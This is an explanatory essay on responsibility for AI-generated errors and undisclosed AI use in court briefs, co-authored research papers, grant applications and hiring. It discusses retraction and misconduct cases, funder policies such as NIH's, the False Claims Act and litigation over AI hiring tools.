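Not knowing that a tool uses AI is a better excuse when the complaint is about disclosure. A lawyer might honestly certify that she prepared a brief without AI, not realizing that the search engine and grammar checker she used both rely on it. A court that wants accurate certificates would do better to name the kinds of tool it means.

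### Checking the cases instead of the author

Readers may be better at judging whether a text is true than at telling whether a machine wrote it. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), a study of news items written mostly by older models, participants recognised false machine-written items as false 75% of the time but as machine-written only 59% of the time. They recognised accurate machine-written items as true 66% of the time but as machine-written only 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing. An accurate machine-written brief may therefore be the hardest kind to spot, though it also does the court the least harm.

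A legal database gives a definite answer about whether each of the nine cases exists. A detector gives only a probability for the whole document, which may reflect nothing more than the use of a grammar tool. Even if the detector correctly identified whether a person or a machine wrote the brief, it would not show which of the cases were real.

A California appeals court took this approach in December 2025, after the other side accused a Los Angeles lawyer, Fahim Farivar, of filing AI fabrications. His brief contained false quotations and misstated cases. The judges ordered him to pay $7,500 without needing to decide whether he had used AI, reasoning that whoever signs a brief is responsible for its inaccuracies, according to Bloomberg Law's *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse* (2025).

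Looking up a cited case is easy, but lawyers on both sides skip it. In *Noland*, another California case from 2025, the judges refused to award the sanctions money to the opposing lawyers, who had apparently not noticed the fabricated citations until the court raised them, according to the National Law Review. Because the check is easy, there is a solid basis for claiming that the partner should have known the cases were false, but usually not for claiming that the partner should have known a chatbot was used. The first claim was as sound in 2023 as it is now, because case databases are much older than chatbots.

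Accuracy is sometimes hard to check. A senior scientist cannot confirm a colleague's measurements by searching for them. Other texts contain almost nothing to verify. An AI-written account of why an applicant wants to be a doctor may be accurate and still mislead a reader who wanted to know how the applicant writes.

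## Should co-authors answer for AI use they did not know about?

A senior scientist who cannot confirm a colleague's measurements still puts their name on the paper and takes credit for it. If the colleague secretly used a chatbot that invented some of the references, the senior scientist is in much the same position as the partner who signed the brief. But a judge can question each of the few people who sign a brief, while a paper may have twenty authors in several countries, most of whom understand only part of it.

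Researchers disagree about how much of a paper each co-author answers for. Some think each author answers for the whole paper, so a co-author who didn't know a colleague had used a chatbot should still have checked. Others think each author answers for their own part and may trust colleagues for the rest, so the same co-author did nothing wrong.

### What the authorship rules ask

Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* requires every author to contribute substantially to the study's design or data, help write the paper or review it critically, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for "all aspects of the work". The committee also says that authors should be able to identify which co-authors are responsible for the other parts of the work, and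 should have confidence in the integrity of their co-authors' contributions.

Both sides can quote this. "All aspects" sounds like joint responsibility. But authors agree to make sure that someone properly investigates and resolves any questions about accuracy or integrity, which a co-author can do after publication without having checked every line beforehand. The part about knowing who did what would also have little purpose if everyone had to check everything.

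The Council of Science Editors' *Authorship and Authorship Responsibilities* holds authors accountable for their own parts of a paper and expects them to know who is responsible for the other parts. By contrast, arXiv, the site where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, told authors in January 2023 that they "each individually take full responsibility" for everything in a paper, however they produced it, including incorrect references from AI tools. The next month, the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, stated that authors are fully responsible for their manuscripts, including the parts an AI tool produced, but it did not specify whether that meant each author or the group.

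ICMJE (2026) expanded its guidance on AI in January. Under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, journals should ask at submission whether the authors used AI, and authors who did should explain how in the cover letter and the paper. Failing to disclose may count as misconduct in some circumstances. *Editors' Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* warns editors that authors may not disclose AI use even when asked, and the disclosure studies have confirmed that this happens.

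These duties fall mainly on the person who used the tool. But the corresponding author, who deals with the journal for all the authors, may honestly answer "no" to its question about AI use when a colleague would have had to answer "yes", as the partner might on a court's form. Journals could avoid this by asking each author separately.

### The Hong Kong fertility paper

In October 2025 the journal *China Population and Development Studies* published a paper on forty years of falling birth rates in Hong Kong. The first author was a doctoral student at the University of Hong Kong, and the corresponding author was Paul Yip, a professor there. Some of the paper's references did not exist. Yip told Hong Kong reporters that the student had used an AI tool to help with the references and had not checked the result.

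*谁的锅？* ("Whose fault is it?"), a Chinese article by 李 and 梅 (2026), reports that Yip then asked the journal to retract the paper, which it did on December 15. The university announced that he had stepped down as associate dean of the social sciences faculty and from research-related posts, and that the student would go through its normal disciplinary process.

The student was the originator. If Yip did not know about the tool when the paper went to the journal, he was an unwitting intermediary, and he was right to ask for the retraction once he found out. The student faced discipline, which is a response to a person's own conduct. Yip gave up a senior post, which can be a way of accepting responsibility for other people's work, as when a minister resigns over a department's mistake, and does not require proof that he was dishonest.

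Yip was probably better placed than most co-authors to prevent the error, because he could have told the student how to use the tool or asked for a copy of each source. A third author who had contributed only a statistical model would have had no such authority over the student, but would be just as responsible under arXiv's wording.

### Papers whose authors answered together

Two Israeli researchers published a commentary on the ageing brain in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, in September 2025. The journal's editors later noticed references they could not verify. According to 李 and 梅, most of the dozen or so references did not appear in public databases. The researchers explained that they had given Microsoft Copilot the PubMed numbers of the papers they wanted to cite, asked it to turn them into formatted references, and not checked the output. They had also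 made a figure with generative AI, which the journal forbids unless the software is the subject of the research. *PNAS* retracted the commentary on July 6, 2026.

A PubMed number identifies a single paper in the US National Library of Medicine's index, so the authors probably had real papers in mind. But the title and authors can't be worked out from the number, so a language model that doesn't look it up has to guess them. Either author could have typed the numbers into PubMed and found the correct references in a few minutes.

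In this case the authors acknowledged the mistake together, so the journal did not need to decide which of them had used Copilot. The next group of authors gave no explanation. In May 2026 the two editors of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* and their deputy published an editorial in the journal about attacks on academic freedom. Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* found that at least nine of the editorial's 31 references pointed to articles that did not exist or gave the wrong journal or authors. Two professors confirmed they had not written articles the editorial attributed to them. The editorial also paraphrased a real article but cited one of the invented ones as the source.

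The publisher, Taylor & Francis, asked the three authors for details to verify the references. Their replies did not resolve the problem, and the publisher retracted the editorial on November 12, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal's editors for fake references* (2026). Nobody has established that the authors used AI, although invented references with real scholars' names are typical of AI-written text.

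The publisher could not tell who had caused the errors, so it could not have held anyone responsible if only that person had to answer for them. Even so, the editorial is not a pure example of joint responsibility. Under the ICMJE's rules, authors should be able to say who was responsible for each part and help resolve questions about it. The three authors could not explain nine bad references, so they failed to do this, whichever of them wrote the list and even if two of them were blameless when the editorial appeared.

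### A supervisor who did not check

Norwegian investigators have examined what a co-author should have done before publication. In February 2025 a library at a Norwegian university received a warning about an article by a doctoral student, the student's supervisor and a professor abroad. Librarians could not find five of the article's references, or one reference cited in another article by the student and the supervisor. The two blamed repeated revisions, translation and a language-editing company. The company replied that it was careful about changing references and always delivered its edits as tracked changes.

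The university's ethics committee thought AI was clearly the most likely cause, although the student denied using it. It found both authors guilty of misconduct because it held that a co-author answers for the whole article as much as the first author does. They appealed, and in March 2026 the national investigation committee, Granskingsutvalget (2026), reversed the finding. The national committee thought nobody had clearly shown how the errors arose. The false references were mostly in the introductions, the authors had since supplied real replacements for four of the six, and the corrections changed only one word of the text. The errors were closer to carelessness than to inventing data.

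The committee then discussed the duties of a supervisor who is also a co-author, although it no longer needed to. The supervisor had argued that the student was responsible for those passages and that academics do not check their co-authors' references. As evidence, the supervisor reported asking the university's vice-rector for research, who replied, "No, I have never checked my co-authors' references."

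The committee did not accept that this was the general custom. It reasoned that supervision alone does not require uncovering every error in references that look correct. But it read the ICMJE's fourth condition as a strict standard of care that by default makes every author answerable for the whole work. Authors who want to divide responsibility should make an agreement they can document. These two had no written agreement, only a shared understanding that they expressed after the problem emerged. Being both supervisor and co-author raised the supervisor's duty further, and the committee found "some degree" of negligence. In a companion decision, Granskingsutvalget's *Uttalelse i klagesak* (2026), it found the student negligent without that qualification, because an author needs a reliable system for keeping track of references.

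Here joint responsibility means a duty to take care, with more expected of some authors than others. The weak point is the committee's reason for thinking the supervisor should have noticed, which was that five false references gave the supervisor more chances than one would have. That is true only of someone who looks references up, because five convincing references are no more suspicious than one to someone who merely reads them.

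A co-author who picked five of the education editorial's 31 references at random and searched for them would have had about an 85% chance of finding at least one of the nine bad ones. If only one of the 31 had been bad, the chance would have been about 16%. A quick spot check will therefore probably find a problem when a chatbot has made up many of the references, but it will probably miss a single made-up one. It seems fair to blame a co-author more for missing many than for missing one.

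### When not checking becomes misconduct

A finding of misconduct can end a research career, so regulators require more than ordinary carelessness. The US rules on federally funded health research exclude honest error. A finding under those rules requires evidence that, more likely than not, the researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly and departed significantly from the accepted practices of the relevant research community.

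Suppose an American professor is the senior author of a paper whose references a student's chatbot invented. The professor neither intended the false references nor knew of them. Recklessness means indifference to a known risk, so a professor who had no idea that the student used a chatbot was not reckless, even if a more careful person would have asked. A professor who had caught the same student submitting invented references before, and signed the next paper without checking its references, probably was. Most professors who knew only that students in general use chatbots and that chatbots invent references would probably escape a finding of recklessness, because the known risk has to concern the particular work.

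The requirement about accepted practices also helps the professor. If the Norwegian vice-rector's habit is common, a co-author who checks nothing has not departed from what other researchers do. A court deciding negligence can find a whole profession's habits careless, as Judge Learned Hand did with the tugboat owners, but this definition of misconduct compares researchers with others in their profession. It also covers only fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. Fabrication means making up data or results, so an invented reference in an introduction may not qualify.

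Once a reader has reported the problem, the professor would be acting knowingly if they presented the same references in a new paper or progress report.

Scandinavian rules set a slightly lower threshold, since gross negligence can include a person who never thought about the risk at all.

| Country | State of mind needed for misconduct | Whether invented references count |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Intentional, knowing or reckless | Doubtful, since fabrication means making up data or results |
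| Denmark | Intentional or grossly negligent | Yes, if their use is undisclosed and more than trivial |
| Norway | Intentional or grossly negligent | Yes, if they distort the account of existing knowledge or the claims have no basis in real literature |
| Sweden | Intentional or grossly negligent | The national board has counted them in a doctoral thesis |

Whether co-authors answer for a false passage can depend on who wrote it. Nævnet for Videnskabelig Uredelighed's *Årsberetning 2025* (2026), the annual report of Denmark's research misconduct board, describes a research application from a group of 20 partners that contained eight references invented by generative AI. The references were in the introduction, which a consulting firm had written. The researchers named in the complaint had not worked on that passage, and they had reviewed the whole application before submission, as their own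 guidelines required. The board held that the references were fabricated but that the researchers had not been grossly negligent.

Three months later the board found Hans Bonde, a former professor at the University of Copenhagen, guilty of misconduct. He had submitted a manuscript whose introduction contained ten invented passages with references. One of the supposed authors was called John Doe, according to University Post's *When does an AI error become research misconduct?*. Bonde withdrew the manuscript after the journal's editor noticed. The board gave no weight to his explanation that he had been under personal pressure. Bonde disputes the decision. A law professor who wrote an opinion at his request argues that "data" in the Danish statute generally means primary sources, not background literature.

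So the man who used the tool was guilty, and the people who had only reviewed someone else's text were not. But the applicants could show who had written the introduction. Three co-authors who cannot show who did what would not have that defence, which is a good reason to keep a record.

Thomas Riis, another Copenhagen law professor, compared a reference from AI to one from a colleague, which a researcher must also trace to its source before using. He was talking about people who add the reference themselves. If the same duty applied to everyone named on the paper, co-authors would be at fault for the ordinary practice that the Danish board had just excused.

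In 2026, Sweden's national misconduct board dismissed a case against Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, that followed an anonymous complaint alleging that her book *The AI Paradox* contained references invented by AI. Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026) quotes her reply that she had made "ordinary editing mistakes" and that no references were fabricated. Under Swedish law, misconduct must be a serious departure from good practice committed intentionally or through gross negligence, so a dismissal does not settle whether every reference was correct.

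The same board had found misconduct in a doctoral thesis at Lund University with 14 fabricated references. The researcher denied using AI tools, blamed stress and reference software, and kept the doctorate, according to Lundagård's *AI use suspected in Lund University doctoral thesis*. The supervisor and the examining committee had approved the thesis without noticing the problem, but they were not co-authors, since a thesis has a single author.

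### Is joint responsibility fair?

The simplest argument for joint responsibility is that authors share credit for the whole paper. Every author lists it on their CV, and a hiring committee does not usually discount the parts that someone else wrote. It seems odd for an author to take credit for the whole paper but not responsibility for invented references in a co-author's section.

Joint responsibility also gives co-authors a reason to ask how a colleague compiled the references. Without it, they might prefer not to know, as Judge Underhill feared lawyers would under the bad-faith test. Journal editors cannot see how a research group works, and the group can more easily decide who should check what.

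But research needs people to rely on work they cannot judge. A statistician and a group of biologists may write a paper together because neither can do the other's part, and they would gain nothing from collaborating if each had to redo the other's work. Grens's *University of Gothenburg Moves to Fire Professor for Misconduct* describes an older Swedish case in which a professor had manipulated images in seven papers. The university cleared all her co-authors.

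Punishing every co-author may also discourage them from reporting problems. A co-author who discovers invented references after publication will be tempted to stay quiet if telling the journal brings the same penalty as being caught, and few readers look up references. Sharing responsibility among all the authors can also lead to less checking than giving it to one person, because in a group of twenty, each may assume that someone else has checked.

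The objection that co-authors lack the expertise to check each other's work is strong for images, measurements and statistical models. It is weak for false references, because any author can look up whether a paper exists, even in a field they know nothing about. The co-author who knows the literature can then judge whether a real paper supports the claim. When the complaint is only that a colleague hid their use of AI, a co-author has as little chance of finding out as the partner did.

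A workable rule would make one named author responsible for confirming that every reference exists, and would expect the others to make sure that someone had that job. Some medical journals, including *The BMJ*, already ask authors to name a guarantor who accepts responsibility for the whole work. The rule would not require a statistician to audit a bibliography. It would have caught the false references in the Hong Kong paper if the guarantor had checked them, but it would not stop a guarantor from confirming references without checking.

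### Retraction without blame

COPE's guidance treats retraction as a way to correct the literature, not to punish authors, so a journal can retract a paper because its references are unreliable without first deciding who is responsible. The publisher of the education editorial did roughly that.

Editors disagree about when a false reference calls for retraction. In a comment in *The Lancet* that 李 and 梅 describe, Howard Bauchner of Boston University argues that inventing a reference is misconduct and that journals should retract any paper with a fabricated one. The Norwegian committee instead wanted the journals to publish corrected versions and take down the old ones, because the articles' claims still held with the real references in place. Correction is more proportionate when authors can show what they meant to cite, but it would not have worked for the education editorial, whose authors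 could not verify their references. But when Topaz and colleagues screened biomedical papers for fabricated references, 98.4% of the affected papers had been neither corrected nor retracted.

Retraction is less neutral for authors than COPE intends. Retraction Watch also reports that a journal retracted economist Riccardo Ciacci's paper on Sweden's ban on buying sex after other economists criticised his analysis. Nobody accused him of misconduct, but he says he lost a promotion and research funding because of the retraction. Two of the Gothenburg professor's papers had also been retracted by the time the university cleared her co-authors, who lost those publications although they had done nothing wrong.

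Journals can reduce this harm by explaining in the notice, for instance, that one author used a chatbot to format the references and the others did not know. A hiring committee can then judge each author accordingly. More of the harm would fall on the author who used the tool, which those who think the fault lies in concealment would welcome. But editors can write such a notice only if the authors know who did what and agree on it. Where nobody can explain the references, as with the education editorial, editors have to treat every author alike.

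## Grants and hiring, where the origin of a text can matter even when it is accurate

A co-author who looks up every reference removes most of the risk of a retraction over invented ones, whoever compiled the list. But some institutions also limit how much of a text a machine may write, and checking facts doesn't prevent someone from breaking that kind of rule. A grant application can be entirely accurate and still break the funder's rules because somebody had a chatbot draft one section and did not mention it.

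Funders and employers have a reason for such rules that judges mostly lack. A judge wants to know whether the law supports an argument, and that does not depend on who wrote it. A funder reads a proposal partly as evidence that the applicants can think up good research and carry it out, and an employer reads a cover letter partly as a sample of the applicant's work. Text written by a chatbot is weaker evidence about the applicant, even if every sentence is correct.

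### The NIH policy on applications developed by AI

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, adopted a rule of this kind in July 2025, in notice NOT-OD-25-132. When it printed the notice in the government's official journal that August, NIH explained that it expects research teams to propose original ideas, but accepted AI help with "limited aspects" of an application (NIH, 2025). According to a corrected printing, NIH does not regard an application as the applicant's original ideas if AI substantially developed it or any section of it (NIH, 2025).

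The policy covers applications due on or after September 25, 2025. If NIH detects AI use after making an award, it may refer the case to the Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct investigations in federally funded health research. NIH may also refuse to cover costs, withhold future awards, and suspend or end the grant.

The same notice limits each lead researcher to six applications a year. In a May 2026 reminder written with the integrity office, NIH (2026) said the limit was partly a response to the growing number of applications generated with AI. The limit has not reduced the total. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports a record of 33,640 applications for the May 2026 funding round and more than 35,000 already under review for January 2027.

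The policy is still in force, as the University of California, San Francisco told its researchers in June 2026 in its *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*. Since October, federal agencies have had to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official documents. But NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026) gives the new term the old legal definition, so the name change should not affect the policy.

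Neither the notice nor the May reminder gives a threshold for "substantially". Suppose a researcher writes ten pages of notes on an original idea and asks a chatbot to turn them into prose. The ideas are the researcher's, but it is hard to deny that AI developed the text. The policy is meant to protect original ideas, but a detector can only examine wording. NIH is therefore more likely to catch this researcher than one who took an idea from a chatbot and wrote the text without AI.

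### What British and European funders ask

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, accepts much more help from AI. Its policy, *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment*, allows applicants to use AI to develop hypotheses, summarise data or write an abstract, but expects them to be open about it. They do not need to mention using AI to translate the application, improve its English or shorten it. They must not have AI generate an application, or a section of one, "without human involvement". Reviewers must not speculate about whether applicants used AI or take it into account.

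Wellcome, a large charity that funds health research, has the same ban and gives the same examples, but it requires applicants to declare substantive AI use on the form. According to Wellcome's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in our grant application process*, declarations play no part in the assessment, and Wellcome investigates any concern that someone has misused AI. Seven British funders and research bodies, including these two, repeated the ban in June 2026 in the Research Funders Policy Group's *Funders joint statement*.

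The European Research Council (ERC) has in effect adopted the signature view for grants. It sets no specific limit on applicants' use of AI. It treats help from AI like help from other people, and neither relieves the author of "full and sole authorship responsibilities" (ERC 2023, last updated March 2026). Its president, Maria Leptin, called a ban "unpoliceable" in 2024, according to Science|Business' *AI has a place in research, but not in evaluation*.

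### When the grant writer used a chatbot

Suppose a professor leading a grant application for a study of kidney disease pays a freelance writer to draft the section on why the research matters. The writer pastes the professor's notes into a chatbot, tidies the result and sends it back. The professor checks every reference and figure, finds them all correct, and signs the application.

| Funder | Limit on AI | Disclosure | The professor's position |
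|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | AI must not substantially develop any section | Advised | NIH can refuse the application or end the grant |
| UKRI | AI must not generate any section without human involvement | Expected for substantive use | Probably within the limit, though the application omits something |
| Wellcome | Same as UKRI | Required for substantive use | Probably within the limit, but the form is wrong |
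| ERC | None specific to AI | No specific rule | No breach if the content is sound |

A careful intermediary, who reads and revises what comes in, will usually obey the British ban without knowing that it applies. In this case, the writer chose the notes and edited the result, and the professor read it, so people were involved throughout. The same care may not be enough for the professor to comply with the NIH rule, since correcting a section that AI developed does not necessarily change who or what developed it.

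NIH can refuse the application without asking what the professor knew. That seems fair enough, because a refusal need not imply blame, and the professor can apply again. Ending a grant two years later is much harsher. The university, which receives the money, may have to absorb costs that NIH will not cover, and research staff who never saw the application could lose their salaries. NIH does not have to use these powers, though, so it could leave an honest professor's grant alone.

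A university also has some duty to monitor the people who help with its applications. NIH's *4.1 Public Policy Requirements and Objectives* requires recipients to have ways of monitoring whether their employees and contractors comply with federal requirements. If false or misrepresented information led to a grant, NIH may use any available remedy.

A misconduct finding against the professor is unlikely, because it requires at least recklessness. It also requires a recognised kind of misconduct. In its May reminder, NIH wrote that using AI to copy substantial portions of text without disclosure could be plagiarism, and that presenting nonexistent references as real could be fabrication of data. The second is a broader reading of fabrication than the federal definition suggests. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other fields of American science, counts misconduct committed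 through "other persons, entities, or tools", so researchers cannot avoid a finding by having a ghostwriter commit the misconduct for them. That doesn't describe a professor whose ghostwriter didn't disclose using AI.

The professor may also have signed a statement about the application. NIH requires universities to obtain a signed assurance from the lead researcher before submitting an application. On Georgia Tech's *eRouting Addendum for NIH Grant Applications* (2026), researchers certify that the information is true "to the best of my knowledge", which the professor could sign honestly. UCSF also has researchers certify, in a sentence without that qualification, that AI did not substantially develop the application or any section of it, so a professor there could have made a false statement without knowing it.

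The professor could have avoided this by emailing the writer to ask about AI or by banning it in the contract, and the writer could have avoided it just as easily by mentioning the chatbot. This is a good case for the concealment view, since only the writer knew and nothing in the text would have warned the professor.

### "Knowingly" under the False Claims Act

The university official who submits the application is even less involved in the writing. NIH's *1.1 Abbreviations* describes this person as authorised to act for the applicant and to take on the legal obligations that come with a grant. A large university may submit thousands of applications a year, so the official cannot know how each was written and relies on the researchers' assurances.

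Such officials worry most about the False Claims Act, which makes people who knowingly submit false claims for federal money liable for three times the government's loss, plus penalties. It also covers anyone who knowingly causes someone else to submit one. Private whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what it recovers, so a member of the professor's laboratory who knew about the chatbot would have a financial reason to report it.

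Under the definition in the U.S. Code, people act knowingly if they have actual knowledge that information is false, or if they act in "deliberate ignorance" or "reckless disregard" of whether it is true. Nobody has to prove intent to defraud the government. The Ninth Circuit's *USA. v. C.W. Roen Construction* (1999) confirms that negligence and innocent mistakes are not enough. The false statement must also have mattered to the decision to pay, according to the Eleventh Circuit's model jury instruction, *12.2 False Claims Act*.

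A professor who never thought to ask the writer about AI was at most negligent. If the writer returned twelve polished pages forty minutes after receiving the notes, and the professor wondered how but decided not to ask, that is close to a textbook case of deliberate ignorance. The official who relied on the professor's assurance is safe unless somebody had warned the research office. If the writer knew of the NIH policy, the writer has the most to fear, because letting the professor sign the certificate may have caused a false claim.

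The requirement that the falsehood mattered could help either side. NIH has announced that it will not consider applications substantially developed by AI, which suggests that the truth would have changed its decision. But if NIH turned out to have kept paying many grants despite knowing that the applications involved AI, a defendant could argue that the policy made little difference in practice.

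In 2023, the Supreme Court considered what happens when the rule itself is vague. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu*, whistleblowers accused pharmacy chains of overcharging Medicare and Medicaid, which required pharmacies to bill at their "usual and customary" prices. Akin Gump's *False Claims Act Knowledge Element After Schutte* describes evidence that Safeway charged $10 on 94% of its cash sales of a 90-day supply of a cholesterol drug. The whistleblowers said the chains had reported higher prices to the government. The chains replied that "usual and customary" was open to interpretation and that a reasonable company could have read it their way.

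The justices unanimously rejected that as a complete defence. According to the law firm Severson & Werson's summary of the decision, liability depends on what the defendant actually believed, not on what a reasonable person might have concluded. "Substantially developed by AI" is an equally vague phrase. A professor who privately thought the writer's section broke the policy could not escape liability by finding a lawyer who read the policy more narrowly. But a professor who sincerely thought the section complied would not be acting knowingly just because NIH disagreed, unless they had seen a serious risk of being wrong and ignored it.

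The justices left open whether someone can be reckless about a risk so obvious that they should have seen it, but did not. Most professors know that freelance writers use chatbots. If a professor never considered that their own freelancer might, the answer could determine whether the professor was reckless or merely careless.

### How reviewers treat proposals that used AI

Reviewers do not seem to mark down proposals written with AI, at least when nobody points out the AI use. For *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026), Qian, Wen and colleagues obtained confidential NSF and NIH proposals, including rejected ones, from two large American universities. They compared the wording of each abstract with abstracts from 2021 and with GPT-3.5 rewrites of those abstracts to estimate the share of its sentences that a model had modified. From 2023, the abstracts fell into two groups, one with almost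 no sign of AI and the other with roughly 10% to 15% of sentences modified.

At NIH, moving from the lower quartile of AI use to the upper one was associated with an increase of about four percentage points in the chance of funding. The researchers compared each applicant's proposals with one another, so the difference does not simply reflect stronger applicants using more AI. They found no such relationship at NSF and do not claim that AI caused the difference at NIH. Most of the proposals predate the 2025 policy.

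The study does give some support to NIH's worry about originality. Proposals with more AI involvement were closer in content to projects that the same agency had funded the year before. Among NSF awards, projects at the upper quartile of AI use ranked about five percentile points lower for distinctiveness than those at the lower quartile. Having a model rewrite the 2021 abstracts barely changed their distinctiveness, which suggests that the ideas, and not only the wording, had become more alike. If so, NIH reviewers may have been rewarding the less original proposals that the policy is meant to discourage.

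The policy would be hard to enforce by reading the text. In *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, Naser (2026) counted 68 words and phrases that language models overuse in 221,425 abstracts of funded projects. After the release of ChatGPT, the frequency of these words rose 52% at NSF, 27% at NIH and 54% at UKRI. He estimates that at least 1.4% to 3.7% of the NIH abstracts since then had substantial help from AI. But the words have recently become rarer at NSF and UKRI, and he cannot tell whether researchers are using AI less, have learned to avoid those words, or have moved to newer models that use them less. He warns against basing policy on such markers.

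UKRI has a way to test for originality that does not depend on wording. From October 2026 it is using in-person checks, such as interviews, for awards it considers higher-risk, and its applicants may not use generative AI in interviews. The professor who thought of the kidney study could explain it in an interview, even if someone else or an AI drafted the section about its importance.

### CV writers, recruiters and referees

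Job applications also reach employers through other people. An applicant may pay a professional to write a CV, a recruiter may reformat it before forwarding it, and a former manager may sign a reference that someone else drafted. Any of them may use a chatbot without mentioning it.

Applicants who pay a CV writer, unlike the partner with the brief, already know the facts. If the writer uses a chatbot and it adds a team of twelve that the applicant never managed, the applicant can tell that this is false without checking a database. Even applicants who didn't know about the chatbot are careless if they send the CV without reading it, and lying if they read it and leave the line in.

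Not knowing that AI wrote a text is a much better excuse if the employer's form says that applicants must not use AI. An applicant who ticks the box without knowing makes a false statement but believes it, which is unlikely to count as deceit. Employers seldom need to sue, though, because most American employers can reject an applicant or dismiss a new employee without proving fault. Applicants therefore have far less protection than lawyers, who at least get a hearing, and an AI detector's false alarm could end an application without the applicant learning why.

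When a recruiter asks a chatbot to improve a CV, the recruiter is the originator, and the applicant may never see the version the employer receives. If that version contains an invented qualification, the applicant has said nothing false. An employer who relied on it could have a claim against the recruiter for negligent misrepresentation. Applicants can protect themselves by asking for a copy of what the recruiter sends.

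Referees often ask candidates to write a first draft, and a candidate may get one from a chatbot. A referee who signs it may not know that a machine wrote it, but does know that they did not. An employer who reads a warm and detailed letter as a sign that the referee knows the candidate well is misled whether a chatbot or the candidate wrote it. The referee can still judge whether the letter expresses their real opinion. In England, the House of Lords held in *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1994) that an employer giving a reference must take reasonable care over its accuracy. If a former manager signs a chatbot's letter containing a damaging mistake, the candidate can sue without showing that the manager knew about the mistake or the chatbot.

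Evidence about how employers react depends on whether they know that software helped. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (2023), by Emma van Inwegen, Zanele Munyikwa and John Horton, reports an experiment with nearly half a million people on an online labour platform. Jobseekers offered software that suggested improvements to their CVs were 8% more likely to find work, and employers were no less satisfied with them. The software corrected people's own writing, so the result is weak evidence about CVs written entirely by a chatbot.

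Cui, Dias and Ye, in *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), studied a platform that introduced an AI tool for writing cover letters. Access to the tool raised applicants' chance of a reply, but the link between how well a letter matched the job and whether the employer replied weakened by 51%, and employers paid more attention to work histories. Employers seem to have trusted all the letters less instead of trying to identify the machine-written ones. This loss of trust harms applicants who wrote every word themselves as well as those whose CV writers secretly used a chatbot.

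Employers who are told about AI use are more divided. In one of the experiments by Reif, Larrick and Soll, participants acted as managers choosing between job candidates. Managers who did not use AI were less likely to choose a candidate who used it regularly, while managers who were frequent users tended to prefer such a candidate. The experiment concerned AI use at work, not AI-written applications, but it suggests that the prospects of an applicant whose AI use is discovered depend a good deal on whether the employer uses AI too.

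### Employers who rely on a vendor's score

Employers also act on machine-made material. Many buy software that collects and screens applications, and a manager may see only a score beside each name. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the manager interviews the 45 men and 20 women who score above 70. An AI model trained on the company's past hiring decisions produced the scores, but the manager thinks they are based on years of experience.

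Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination, the manager's ignorance does not necessarily protect the employer. The law forbids intentionally treating people differently because of sex or race. It also forbids disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice excludes one group far more than another, even if no one intended to discriminate. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where a power company had required applicants to pass general aptitude tests designed by outside firms. The Court held that the company's good intentions did not make the tests lawful.

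An employer can defend a practice with a disparate impact by showing that it is related to the job and a business necessity, which is very difficult if the employer doesn't know what a score measures. Applicants who prove disparate impact under Title VII can recover lost pay and have a judge stop the practice, but only those who prove intentional discrimination can win punitive damages. The same division between compensating a loss and punishing a person makes sense for the partner with the brief. The employer pays, and most federal appeals courts do not hold individual managers liable under Title VII.

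The leading case about AI screening is against a vendor, Workday. Derek Mobley, who is Black and over forty and has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed his intentional discrimination claims because he had not described facts suggesting that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. She allowed his disparate impact claims to continue.

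Workday argued that a software company is not an employer. Lin held that Workday could be an employer's agent because its customers had allegedly given it part of the job of rejecting applicants. She added that employers "cannot escape liability for discrimination by delegating their traditional functions" to someone else. None of Workday's customers is a defendant, but her reasoning would apply to a company that trusted a vendor's score without knowing how the vendor produced it.

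In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California preliminarily allowed older applicants to join the age claim as a group. In June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under California's own discrimination law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that under that law the vendor is directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers are liable too. The vendor's liability would therefore not depend on whether a customer knew about the AI.

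Nobody has yet proved that Workday's tools discriminate, and the age claim may not survive on appeal. Federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held that job applicants cannot sue over disparate impact under the federal age discrimination law. Lin disagreed, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal the question immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. As with sanctions for invented cases, the outcome may depend on where the case is heard.

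### State rules on AI in hiring

Several states now have rules specifically about AI in hiring, and they differ on whether an employer's knowledge matters.

| State | In force from | Does it help the employer not to have known? |
|---|---|---|
| California | October 1, 2025 | No, but having tested the tool may help |
| Illinois | January 1, 2026 | No, if AI had a discriminatory effect |
| Texas | January 1, 2026 | Yes, because only intentional discrimination counts |
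| Colorado | January 1, 2027 | Partly, because the law divides liability by fault |

Illinois forbids employers to use AI that "has the effect of" discriminating (McGuireWoods, 2024). California's rules cover tools that score, rank or recommend applicants even if a person makes the final decision. According to Mondaq's *AI-Assisted Hiring Faces a New Compliance Landscape in 2026*, a vendor's assurances will probably carry little weight in California, but an employer's own recent and careful testing can count in its favour. An employer can ask for test results much more easily than a law firm partner can find out who drafted a brief.

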